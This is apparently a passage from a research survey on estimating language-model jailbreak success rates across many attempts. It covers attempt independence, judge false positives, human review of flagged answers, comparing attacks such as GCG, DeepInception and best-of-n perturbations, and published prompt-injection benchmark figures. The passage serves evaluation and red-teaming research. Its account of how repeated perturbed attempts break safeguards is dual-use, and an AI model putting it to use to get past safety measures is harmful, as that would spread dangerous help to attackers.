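They also repeated each request 500 times without perturbing it. Depending on the model, 500 perturbed attempts broke 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as 500 plain repetitions, both at temperature 1. In audio, the ratio was 3 for GPT-4o and 4.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tester who estimated ASR@500 from plain repetitions would therefore greatly underestimate it for an attacker who perturbs requests.

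This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one prompt. Plain wording may have a lower success rate than the average perturbation, and plain repetitions would then do worse even if all the attempts were independent. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to choose perturbations at random, repeat each one many times and compare the results with the same number of fresh perturbations.

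### When the model gives nearly the same answer each time

At temperature 0 a model always picks its most likely next word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Each prompt's success rate is then close to 0 or 1, ρ is close to 1, and a hundred repetitions are little more likely to succeed than one attempt. If a tester put an average rate of 1% over many prompts into the formula, it would give a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred repetitions of one prompt, when the correct figure is about 1%.

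Experiments by Hughes and colleagues largely support this. When they sent successful text prompts again at temperature 0, most prompts either almost always worked or almost never did. Hughes and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding errors and to the way providers spread the computation over many machines. On average, the prompts succeeded again between 15% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. So for many of the successful prompts, the most likely answer was harmless, and the original success at temperature 1 was a lucky draw.

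Repeating the unperturbed text requests 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised ASR, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack still worked at temperature 0 when each attempt used a new random perturbation. After 10,000 attempts per text request, ASR was 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, the smallest difference among the models tested, and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest. Near-deterministic generation therefore undermines the formula only when the prompts also repeat, because new random perturbations can make the attempts independent even if the model adds no randomness of its own.

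It is hard to tell from a table of verdicts whether draws recorded as separate are really one attempt repeated. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they found this problem in their own draws by counting the distinct answers.

### A grid of perturbations and completions

Biroli's experiment best separates the two kinds of repetition. His forecasts used 300 completions of each of 100 perturbations, which also give a measured success rate for each perturbation. These rates differed between perturbations of the same request. A linear readout of the model's internal state at the end of the perturbed prompt, before it generated any output, explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate on held-out data.

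In his fit for the 7B Qwen model with the lenient judge, a request with average values has a success rate of 1.3% per fresh perturbation, and the correlation between completions of the same perturbation is about 0.05. A hundred attempts then give the following results.

| Perturbations | Completions of each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 100 | 31% |

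The loss is smaller than in the invented case because the success rates are less extreme. Ten completions of one perturbation are equivalent to about eight fresh perturbations, and a hundred are equivalent to about 28. The first few extra completions therefore count almost as much as fresh perturbations, but later ones add less and less. The effective-number formula gives 7 and 17, so it overstates the loss.

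On a logarithmic scale, the requests' average success rates in the grid correlated with those in Biroli's separate run of 10,000 perturbations, at 0.85 for the 3B model and 0.96 for the 7B model. This supports the assumption that each request's p is stable from one run to the next. The correlation is weaker evidence about attempts within a run, and it would not reveal a change that multiplied every request's rate by the same factor.

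Noise added inside small open models may not be typical, so the correlation could be quite different for changes to the text or for a commercial service.

### Shared sessions and stored answers

Attempts can also be dependent because they run under shared conditions. If an attacker stays in one conversation, earlier refusals become part of the prompt for the next attempt. If a service cached its answers, a hundred attempts with the same prompt would amount to a single draw. Filters or software versions might also differ between servers, so if a session stays on one server, all its attempts run against the same filter and version.

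Suppose each attempt at a request has a success probability p of 2% in half of all sessions and 0 in the other half. An attacker who makes 100 attempts in one session has a 43% chance of at least one success, while an attacker who starts a new session for each attempt has a 63% chance. Applying the formula to the average rate of 1% gives 63%, which is right for the second attacker but too high for the first. A tester who makes all 100 attempts in a single session would underestimate the second attacker's chance, since such tests would average 43%.

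Bay and Yearick measured the effect of sessions using public records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answering 500 mathematics problems. The model had answered each problem 256 times in each of five separate sessions. If sessions mattered, a problem's success rate would vary between them more than chance would explain. After subtracting the expected sampling noise, they estimated a correlation of 0.0007 between attempts in the same session, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. By the effective-number formula, 256 attempts would still count as 217 independent attempts.

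A correlation this small hardly matters for a problem that the model often solves, but it is less reassuring for the hard requests that determine ASR@k at large k. Suppose a request succeeds at a rate of 0.08% per attempt in one session out of eight and never in the other seven. Its average rate is 0.01% and the correlation is again 0.0007. Yet 10,000 attempts in one session would have a 12.5% chance of at least one success, while the formula gives 63%. An average over 500 mostly easier problems could not reveal such a pattern. Results from a small model answering mathematics questions under fixed settings are also weak evidence about a commercial service that filters harmful requests and may treat a suspicious session differently.

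### Attackers who learn

An attacker who uses earlier failures to choose the next prompt breaks both conditions, because p changes and each attempt depends on earlier ones. Biroli excludes such attacks from his model. If the attacker improves, a forecast from early attempts is too low, and the combinatorial estimate can be too high for small budgets because it mixes the later, better attempts with the early ones.

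An attack might never succeed in its first 50 attempts and then succeed 2% of the time after that. If a tester records 100 attempts, the average success rate is 1%.

| Attempts allowed | Correct chance of success | Calculated from the 100 recorded attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | about 40% on average (combinatorial) |
| 200 | 95% | 87% (formula with p = 1%) |

Learning from earlier attempts may also hurt the attacker. An attacker who keeps refining an idea that cannot work will produce a long series of related failures, and independent attempts with the same average success rate would do better. The safest way to measure an adaptive attack is to treat the whole attack as one draw and repeat it from the beginning. The share of repetitions that succeed within k steps is then an unbiased estimate of the attack's success probability at that budget, even if the steps depend strongly on one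 another.

### Providers who block accounts or change the model

A provider can react too. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 2% chance that the provider blocks the attacker's only account, and p is 1%. The attacker reaches attempt t only if the previous t − 1 attempts all failed without leading to a block, so the chance of success within k attempts is

the sum of p × [(1 − p) × 0.98]^(t − 1) over t = 1 to k.

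For a hundred attempts this is 32%, about half the 63% the formula gives. Even with unlimited attempts it would never exceed 34%. A laboratory test without blocking therefore overstates ASR@k for this attacker, and the error grows with k. A monitored account is also least likely to reach the largest values of k, where forecasts are already the least certain.

An update to the model or its filters partway through a series of attempts can raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a success probability p of 1%. If p stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. If an update cuts p to 0.1% for the last 50, that chance falls to 42%. If the update accidentally raises p to 5%, it rises to 95%.

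A success rate that changes over time does little harm to the estimate if the recorded attempts cover the changes in the same proportions as the attack. In the first case, the rate averages 0.55% over all hundred attempts, and putting that average into the formula also gives 42%. The estimate becomes unreliable when the recorded attempts and the attack fall in different periods. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a study of how to model the reliability of AI agents, lists i.i.d. trials as an assumption behind pass@k. It also tests whether the probabilities of an agent's steps stay constant during a run, and recommends splitting the records if they do not. Attack records that span an update should be tested for a change in success rate, and split if there is one.

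### Why an exponential curve proves nothing about independence

The exponential curves that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted for individual requests don't show that the attempts were independent. The curves come from success counts alone, so they would look nearly the same whatever order the successes came in.

Suppose 1,000 attempts on a request produce ten successes, at attempts 501 to 510. An attacker who starts at a random point in that sequence and makes k consecutive attempts will succeed at least once much less often than the pass@k curve suggests.

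| k | Independent attempts, p = 1% | Estimate from the counts | Runs of k successive attempts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 40.3% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 65.3% | 12.1% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 89.4% | 26.1% |

The second and third columns nearly agree, although the successes are very strongly dependent. Shuffling the record would change the last column but not the third, so the third column can't show this dependence. Hughes and colleagues drew the recorded outcomes in random order, so their published curves have the same limitation.

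In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the phrase "independent attempts" is "not fully correct" for the jailbreak data. The attack ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, which they say makes the question of independence "a bit tricky". They regard this as a minor correction, and their theorems, which concern the distribution of p, do not depend on it. But a record that ends at the first success contains only one success, so it cannot show whether successes cluster. Comparing the waiting times of many requests does not solve the problem either. If the success rate seems to fall over time, failures may make further failures more likely, or the easy requests may already have dropped out.

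### Designs that can test independence

To check for independence, a tester can record the attempts in order and continue after the first success. If attempts on a request are independent with a fixed p, every ordering of the recorded successes and failures is equally likely, so an attempt that follows a success also succeeds with probability (c − 1)/(n − 1). In the example above, that probability is 0.9%, but nine of the ten successes were followed by another. In less obvious cases, the tester can shuffle the order within each request many times and count how often the shuffled records are at least as clustered as the real one.

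Hard requests give few successes, so the tester has to combine results from many requests. If two successes fall at random among n attempts, they are (n + 1)/3 attempts apart on average. Consistently shorter distances across many requests would reveal clustering, even if no single request had enough successes to show it.

Shuffling cannot detect a condition that stays the same for the entire record. To find those, the tester must vary the condition on purpose:

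- For perturbations, generate several completions of each one, as Biroli did, and check whether success counts differ between perturbations by more than chance allows.
- For sessions, repeat the same requests in several separate sessions, as in the data that Bay and Yearick used.
- For changes over time, alternate between requests and record when each attempt took place. If all attempts on one request run on Monday and all attempts on another on Tuesday, an update on Monday night looks like a difference between the requests.

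The most direct check is to run the complete attack many times under the conditions an attacker would face and count how often it succeeds within k attempts. This assumes that the runs are independent but assumes nothing about the attempts within each run. It takes more attempts, but relatively few runs can reveal a large error. With 40 runs of a hundred attempts each, the standard error is about eight percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 63% of the worked case from 37% with reasonable confidence. Establishing a difference of five points would take several hundred runs.

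## Does a recorded success mean real harm?

Even if attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, ASR@k measures only what the judge counts as a success. A judge can flag a harmless answer or miss a harmful one. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the error barely affects a test with one attempt per request, but over a thousand attempts it can produce a false success for most requests.

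### False alarms accumulate

Let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that the judge flags a harmless answer, and take a request on which the model never gives harmful help. If the judge's errors are independent, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| False-positive rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
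| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the chance of at least one false success in 10,000 attempts below 5%, the judge's false positive rate, f, must be below about one in 195,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence would require testing the judge on more than 580,000 harmless answers without an error. A judge that made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless answers could still have an f of 0.3%, which gives a 95% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts.

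Errors often repeat, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers. Suppose f, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags answers, averages 0.1%, but all the errors fall on one twentieth of the requests, where the rate is 2%. After 1,000 attempts per request, false successes affect 5% of the requests, compared with 63% if the errors were spread evenly. But they are harder to detect, because a second flag on the same request may be wrong for the same reason as the first.

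Judge errors can also cluster by perturbation, and Biroli's data contain a likely case. For about 1% of the perturbations of 30 requests, the small Qwen model went into an abnormal internal state. One judge flagged 65% of the answers that followed, while the other flagged 0.4%. Trying fresh perturbations strengthens the attack, but it also raises the chance of a false success. If all of the first judge's flags on these answers were false alarms and it raised none on other perturbations, a hundred completions of one random perturbation would have a 1% chance of producing a false success, and one completion from each of a hundred random perturbations would have a 48% chance.

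A judge that samples its verdicts at random can err even when the answers are identical. For example, it might flag a borderline answer 5% of the time. If the model gives that answer in all 100 attempts, the chance of at least one flag is 99%. At temperature 0, the judge should give the answer the same verdict every time.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required the judge to call an answer harmful ten times in a row instead of once. The requirement made no difference with the judge at temperature 0, so they attribute the drop to the judge's randomness. However, an answer that the judge nearly always flags can still fail the ten-verdict test. Temperature 0 removes the randomness, but the judge can still repeat the same wrong verdict.

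### Why late successes deserve less trust

Let p now be the chance that an attempt produces a truly harmful answer, and h the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The chance that the judge flags an attempt is

r = h × p + f × (1 − p),

and a flagged answer is truly harmful with probability h × p / r. For a judge that misses nothing (h = 1) and has f = 0.1%, this probability is 91% when p = 1%, 50% when p = 0.1% and 9% when p = 0.01%.

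For a single request with a fixed p, a flag on attempt 1,000 is as trustworthy as a flag on attempt 1. Across a set of easy and hard requests, however, a first flag on attempt 1,000 is less trustworthy, because the easy requests have already been flagged by then and it almost certainly comes from a hard one. The next table shows this for a test set in which half the requests have p = 1% and half have p = 0.01%, with the same judge.

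| Attempt of first flag | Share from hard requests | Share truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 84% |
| 100 | 21% | 74% |
| 300 | 66% | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

Extrapolation tries to predict exactly these late successes, since they supply all the growth in ASR at large budgets.

The distortion has a simple form when f is the same for every request and h = 1. In that case 1 − r = (1 − f) × (1 − p), and therefore

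recorded survival at k = (1 − f)^k × real survival at k.

If real survival is 33% at 100 attempts, 16% at 1,000 and 8% at 10,000, a judge with a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1% per attempt records survival of about 30%, 6% and less than 0.001%. False alarms add about f × k to the local exponent, and a true minimum success rate of the same size has the same effect in Halder and colleagues' law. The curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is weak or the judge is inaccurate.

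Harmful answers that the judge misses distort the curve much less. A judge that flags half the harmful answers and makes no other errors halves every success probability p, so the attack appears to need about twice as many attempts. If survival follows a power law, the exponent stays the same.

Testing on held-out attempts does not reveal either error if the same judge scores them. Feng and colleagues, for example, accurately predicted the ASR@1000 that each judge would record.

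### Reviewing the flagged answers

Hughes and colleagues knew about this problem and cite *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which studies how wrong answers get past imperfect checks when a program keeps trying until one passes. To reduce false alarms, Hughes and colleagues' attack program ignored flagged answers that had 50 words or fewer, mostly restated the request, or contained phrases typical of a model trying to decode the scrambled text. The team reclassified the remaining false alarms as failures during their manual review.

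This review removes false successes but can't restore the attempts that were never made because of a false alarm. The attack stops when a response is flagged as a success. If a reader later rejects the flag, the request counts as unbroken, even though most of its attempt budget may be unused. According to Hughes and colleagues, this reclassification made success rates appear to level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, wrongly suggesting a limit. They propose resuming the attack from where it stopped.

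Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for such a plateau in mathematics and programming tasks. Applied to attacks that stop at the first flag, the chance of ending with a truly harmful answer is

(h × p / r) × [1 − (1 − r)^k].

The first factor is the chance that a flag is correct, and the second is the chance of getting at least one flag. As k grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the product levels off at the first factor. The results for the test set with the two groups of requests are as follows.

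| Attempts allowed | Recorded by the judge | Left after review | True ASR, continuing past false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 83.4% | 48.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50.0% | 81.6% |

The reviewed rate is right for an attacker who stops at the first plausible answer. An attacker who can recognise a useless answer will keep trying. For that attacker, the recorded rate is too high and the reviewed rate is too low, so the last column applies.

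Power-law forecasts can miss the plateau. Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 attempts per problem, scored by a simulated judge that made false alarms. The power law's forecasts for up to 8,192 attempts were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for a model based on his formula. With real program tests as the judge, the errors were much closer, at 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for the formula-based model.

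*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the best-of-n attack had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction discounts false flags, but it has the same weakness as reviewing attacks that stopped early, because a false flag doesn't show that further attempts would also have failed.

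Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. In the example with p = 0.01%, a 90% chance that at least one flag is correct requires 25 flags, which takes about 23,000 attempts. All 25 could still be wrong if the judge repeats the same mistake or the model never gives harmful help on that request, so someone has to read the flagged answers to confirm harm.

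### Judges compared with human readers

In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 answers per request, the measured success rate was 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier, 50% using a language model, and about 42% using manual review. The language model and the manual review roughly agreed, which is encouraging but weak evidence because the review was informal and relied on one author's subjective judgement.

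The gap between judges also depends on the attack. For requests translated into languages with little training data, the phrase check gave a success rate of 96.0% and the language model gave 2.7%. On one target model, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. For an attack that hides the request in a nested science-fiction story, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the language model gave 37%, so the language model was not always the stricter judge.

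Biroli's audit is more systematic. He labelled 500 answers from the 3B Qwen model without seeing the judges' verdicts, and left out 37 he was unsure of. He counted an answer as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even in partial or degraded form.

| Verdicts of the two judges | Answers in the full run | Harmful among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged the answer | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
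| Only the lenient judge, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only the lenient judge, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only the strict judge | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flagged the answer | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Weighted by the size of each group, 14% of the answers the lenient judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the strict judge flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, the lenient judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers. At that rate, a request that never yielded anything harmful would have a 76% chance of at least one recorded success within 100 attempts.

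The last row of the table could matter most. If 3 in 96 unflagged answers were harmful, both judges missed about 120,000 harmful answers, while the flagged answers included about 29,000. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but even 1%, the lower end of Biroli's 95% interval, would mean about 38,000 missed. The lenient judge's overall rate of 4.4% might therefore be close to the true rate, even though most of its flags were wrong.

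Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged, drawn from five attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a sample with equal numbers of each, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This "coin flip" result doesn't cover the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output, but it does cover the flagged answers, which determine whether a request counts as broken.

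Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that when three of their judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was typically right no more than 30% of the time. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

He also worked out that a majority vote makes accepted answers more reliable if it lowers the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. On difficult science questions, a majority vote over nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%. On the mathematics problems, it raised false acceptances by 5% and true ones by only 3%.

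A judge's error rate also depends on the model under test. Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues that stronger models' wrong programs pass basic tests more often. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. If the same is true of harmful requests, a tester can't reuse a false-positive rate measured on a weaker model for a stronger one.

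### The reply that the curve keeps its shape

Biroli replies that his conclusions about the curve's form don't depend on the judge, because the log-normal model gave accurate forecasts whether he used the lenient judge, the strict one or only the answers both flagged.

The success rates themselves, however, fell sharply under stricter judging. His fitted constants for the 3B model imply a median success rate per perturbation of 4.6% with the lenient judge, 0.15% with the strict one and 0.05% when both had to agree. The same constants imply an ASR@100 of about 97%, 20% and 10%, respectively. All 10,000 perturbations failed for 0, 5 and 39 of the 400 requests.

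The family of distributions stayed the same, but the curve changed. The spread of ln p across requests was 0.55 with the lenient judge, 1.16 with the strict one and 1.40 when both had to agree, so the curve's steepness changed as well as its height. The lenient judge's false alarms on the hardest requests probably also distorted the end of the curve, where those requests dominate.

The reply therefore supports the choice of a log-normal model more than any forecast made with it. Two imperfect judges can agree on the shape of a curve and both be wrong about how harmful people would rate the answers. No one has plotted the curve using human ratings, which would require labels for far more than 500 answers.

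### How severe an answer has to be

Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions of success rather than errors. Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. Schwinn and colleagues rated answers on five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted them as harmful from level 3 (partial help with caveats or gaps) upward. Nguyen and colleagues used a language-model judge that gave 1 to 5 points each for specificity and convincingness, and their published scoring rule required a total of at least seven points for success.

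As with severity grades, each threshold has its own p and so its own ASR@k curve. If a model gives some relevant content on 5% of attempts and usable help on 0.1%, an attacker needs 14 attempts for an even chance of getting relevant content and 693 for an even chance of getting usable help. Changing the threshold can also reverse the ranking of two attacks.

| Attack | Relevant content, per attempt | Usable help, per attempt | Relevant content within 100 attempts | Usable help within 100 attempts |
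|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 87% | 9.5% |

Changing the threshold can also change how success rates are distributed across requests, and therefore the exponent. A model may discuss almost any topic if asked often enough but lack the knowledge to give working instructions on some topics. ASR@k would then approach 100% if success means relevant content, but level off well below that if success means usable help.

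None of these three definitions requires the answer to be correct. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to assess compliance, so code that doesn't run or instructions that would fail could still count as harmful. This standard is reasonable for studying whether safety training holds. It also suits harassment, where the text itself may be the harm, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The danger of instructions, however, depends on whether they work.

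## Which attack rates can be compared, and what a report should state

Two teams' attack success rates aren't comparable if one team scores a single answer per request and the other scores the most harmful of several hundred, even if they agree on what counts as harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues set out when two attack success rates are comparable, using an analogy from medicine. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, because the two survival rates estimate different quantities.

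### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published ASR as an estimate of a probability in a wider population. To define that probability, a tester has to specify which answers count as successes, where the harmful requests come from, what resources and access the attacker has, and how the outcomes of several attempts combine into one result per request.

The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two probabilities must make sense for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must measure its own probability accurately. A significance test can't fix a comparison that fails either condition, because it accounts only for sampling error.

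The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack with an older one, GCG. The newer attack varies the settings a model uses to choose words, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, the newer attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The newer attack drew 392 answers per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran 500 steps of search and then drew a single answer. The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1. If every request had the same success rate p per attempt, a p of 0.56% would be enough to produce 89% in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

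They also reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The average didn't show that at higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

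Unequal budgets can also make an attack look better than it is when the baseline is a plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a large comparison that gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but tried each unaltered request only once. When they sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone could explain much of the attacks' apparent advantage.

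The same comparison also has a problem with measurement validity, because many of its "harmful" requests were fairly innocent. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Judge error can also undermine a comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

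### Rankings that reverse as the budget grows

Even when two attacks are compared using the same requests, judge and budget, the result may hold only for that budget. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini with one attempt per request, random text changes had a lower success rate than the trained attack model ADV-LLM. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher success rate, and they still did at 1,000.

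An invented example with two systems shows how this can happen. On system X, a tenth of the requests have a 50% chance of success per attempt, and the rest never succeed. On system Y, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts per request | ASR on system X | ASR on system Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 99.996% |

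X has five times Y's average success rate, but Y has the higher ASR from the 11th attempt onwards. Attacks on X succeed only on the same few requests, so further attempts mostly succeed on requests that were already broken. Y gives fewer harmful answers but spreads them over every request. A provider should prefer Y if it is worried about the total number of harmful answers, and X if it is worried about an attacker with a hundred attempts at a particular request.

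The ranking of real models can reverse in the same way. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) attacked two open models with GCG on 100 HarmBench requests. With one answer per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. With 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severely harmful answers. However, the gap at 50 answers is only eight requests, so it is less certain than the gap at one answer.

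Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal whose cause is less clear. They attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with DeepInception, which hides a request in a nested story, and with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception scored 32% with one answer per request, while rewriting scored 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. When both attacks were limited to five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The limit also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Even with the same number of answers, rewriting makes extra calls to the model to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

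### At least one success, or success every time

Results can also differ between runs of the same attack. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks, including best-of-n, on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They judged the responses with two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and repeated each attack with five random seeds. The success rates from the five runs lay within 20 percentage points of one another in most set-ups, but spread over 50 points in one best-of-n set-up.

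These spreads are hard to interpret because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If each prompt has an 80% chance of success, the best and worst of five runs would differ by chance by an average of about 28 points with ten prompts and about 3 points with 1,000. A 20-point spread is therefore unremarkable with ten prompts but would indicate serious instability with 1,000.

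Monteuuis and colleagues use a stricter score, Consistency for Attack Success, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If attempts on a request are independent given its success probability p, the expected score is E[p^k]. At p = 50%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, while all ten succeed 0.1% of the time. As k grows, the score approaches the share of requests with p exactly 1.

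"At least one of k" measures whether someone who needs a harmful answer once can get it within k attempts. "All of k" measures whether a jailbreak works dependably, which matters to someone who publishes a prompt for others to use or builds it into an automated scheme. Monteuuis and colleagues call published success rates inflated because many successful prompts fail when repeated, but that criticism is fair only of claims about reliability.

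The gap between the two scores in their experiments came from the judge's randomness, so the results are also better evidence about judges than about prompts. For one multi-turn attack, 86% of prompts passed all ten evaluations with the judge at temperature 0, compared with 32% at temperature 1. Raising the number of required verdicts changed the attacks' rates but not their ranking.

### Multi-attempt rates from developers and contests

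Developers report multi-attempt rates most often for prompt injection tests, but not all do. VentureBeat compared safety documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score, Meta's test had no multi-attempt rates, and Google had not published an injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

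The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
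| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 5.5% at 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 2.0% at 15 attempts |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had a fixed 4.7% chance of success, the attack success rate would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The measured rate rises much more slowly, so the one-attempt rate is not enough to predict the other two. For Opus 4.6, the two rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, which is the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If this test also had 14 scenarios, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

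The last two rows can be compared because they share a benchmark and a budget. Opus 5's 2.0% and Opus 4.5's 33.6% come from different benchmarks, so they should not be compared, even though Opus 5 faced 15 attempts and Opus 4.5 only ten. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of a wider population, up to 2.3% of that population could still be vulnerable to the same attack, at 95% confidence.

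The unit of k also differs. In Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, k is the number of attempts an automated attacker is allowed in each scenario. Dziemian (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Gray Swan planned it with several developers and two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. The contest's success rates are shares of all attempts.

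A contest's attack success rate depends on who took part and how long they persisted, because contestants can learn from failures and choose where to spend their effort. It doesn't estimate the p of a fixed attack or ASR@k for a typical attacker. Dziemian reports that no model was immune, but with about 21,000 attempts per model, even a model that failed on 0.02% of attempts would have had a 98% chance of failing at least once. The contest is better evidence about which kinds of attack work than about how long a given attacker would need.

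Developers also break results down by how the attack reaches the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported low failure rates for prompt injections sent directly through chat and higher rates for those that arrived through tools and outside content. One average over both routes would depend on how many tests of each kind OpenAI included.

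### Which k stands for a real attacker

Choosing k means assuming how many times attackers will try. Feng and colleagues favour a large k because attackers can automate thousands of parallel attempts. The case for a large k is strongest for models with downloadable weights, since no provider can ban someone who runs the model on their own computer. A large k can also represent many people who each make fewer attempts. If a hundred people each make 100 attempts on the same request, the chance that at least one person succeeds is the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

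The case against large k is that attempts take time and money, and most attackers will give up. In the earlier Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance that the next attempt succeeds shrinks as failures accumulate. An attacker who values a success at 100 times the cost of an attempt has no reason to continue after 36 failures. The limit rises to 396 failures at 1,000 times the cost and 3,996 at 10,000 times. A test with k = 10,000 therefore represents an attacker who values that one answer very highly.

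Rate limits and bans shorten attacks further. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of triggering a ban, 10,000 failures would get about 200 accounts banned. A large k can also hide differences between models, as it did in Anthropic's coding test with the stronger attacker.

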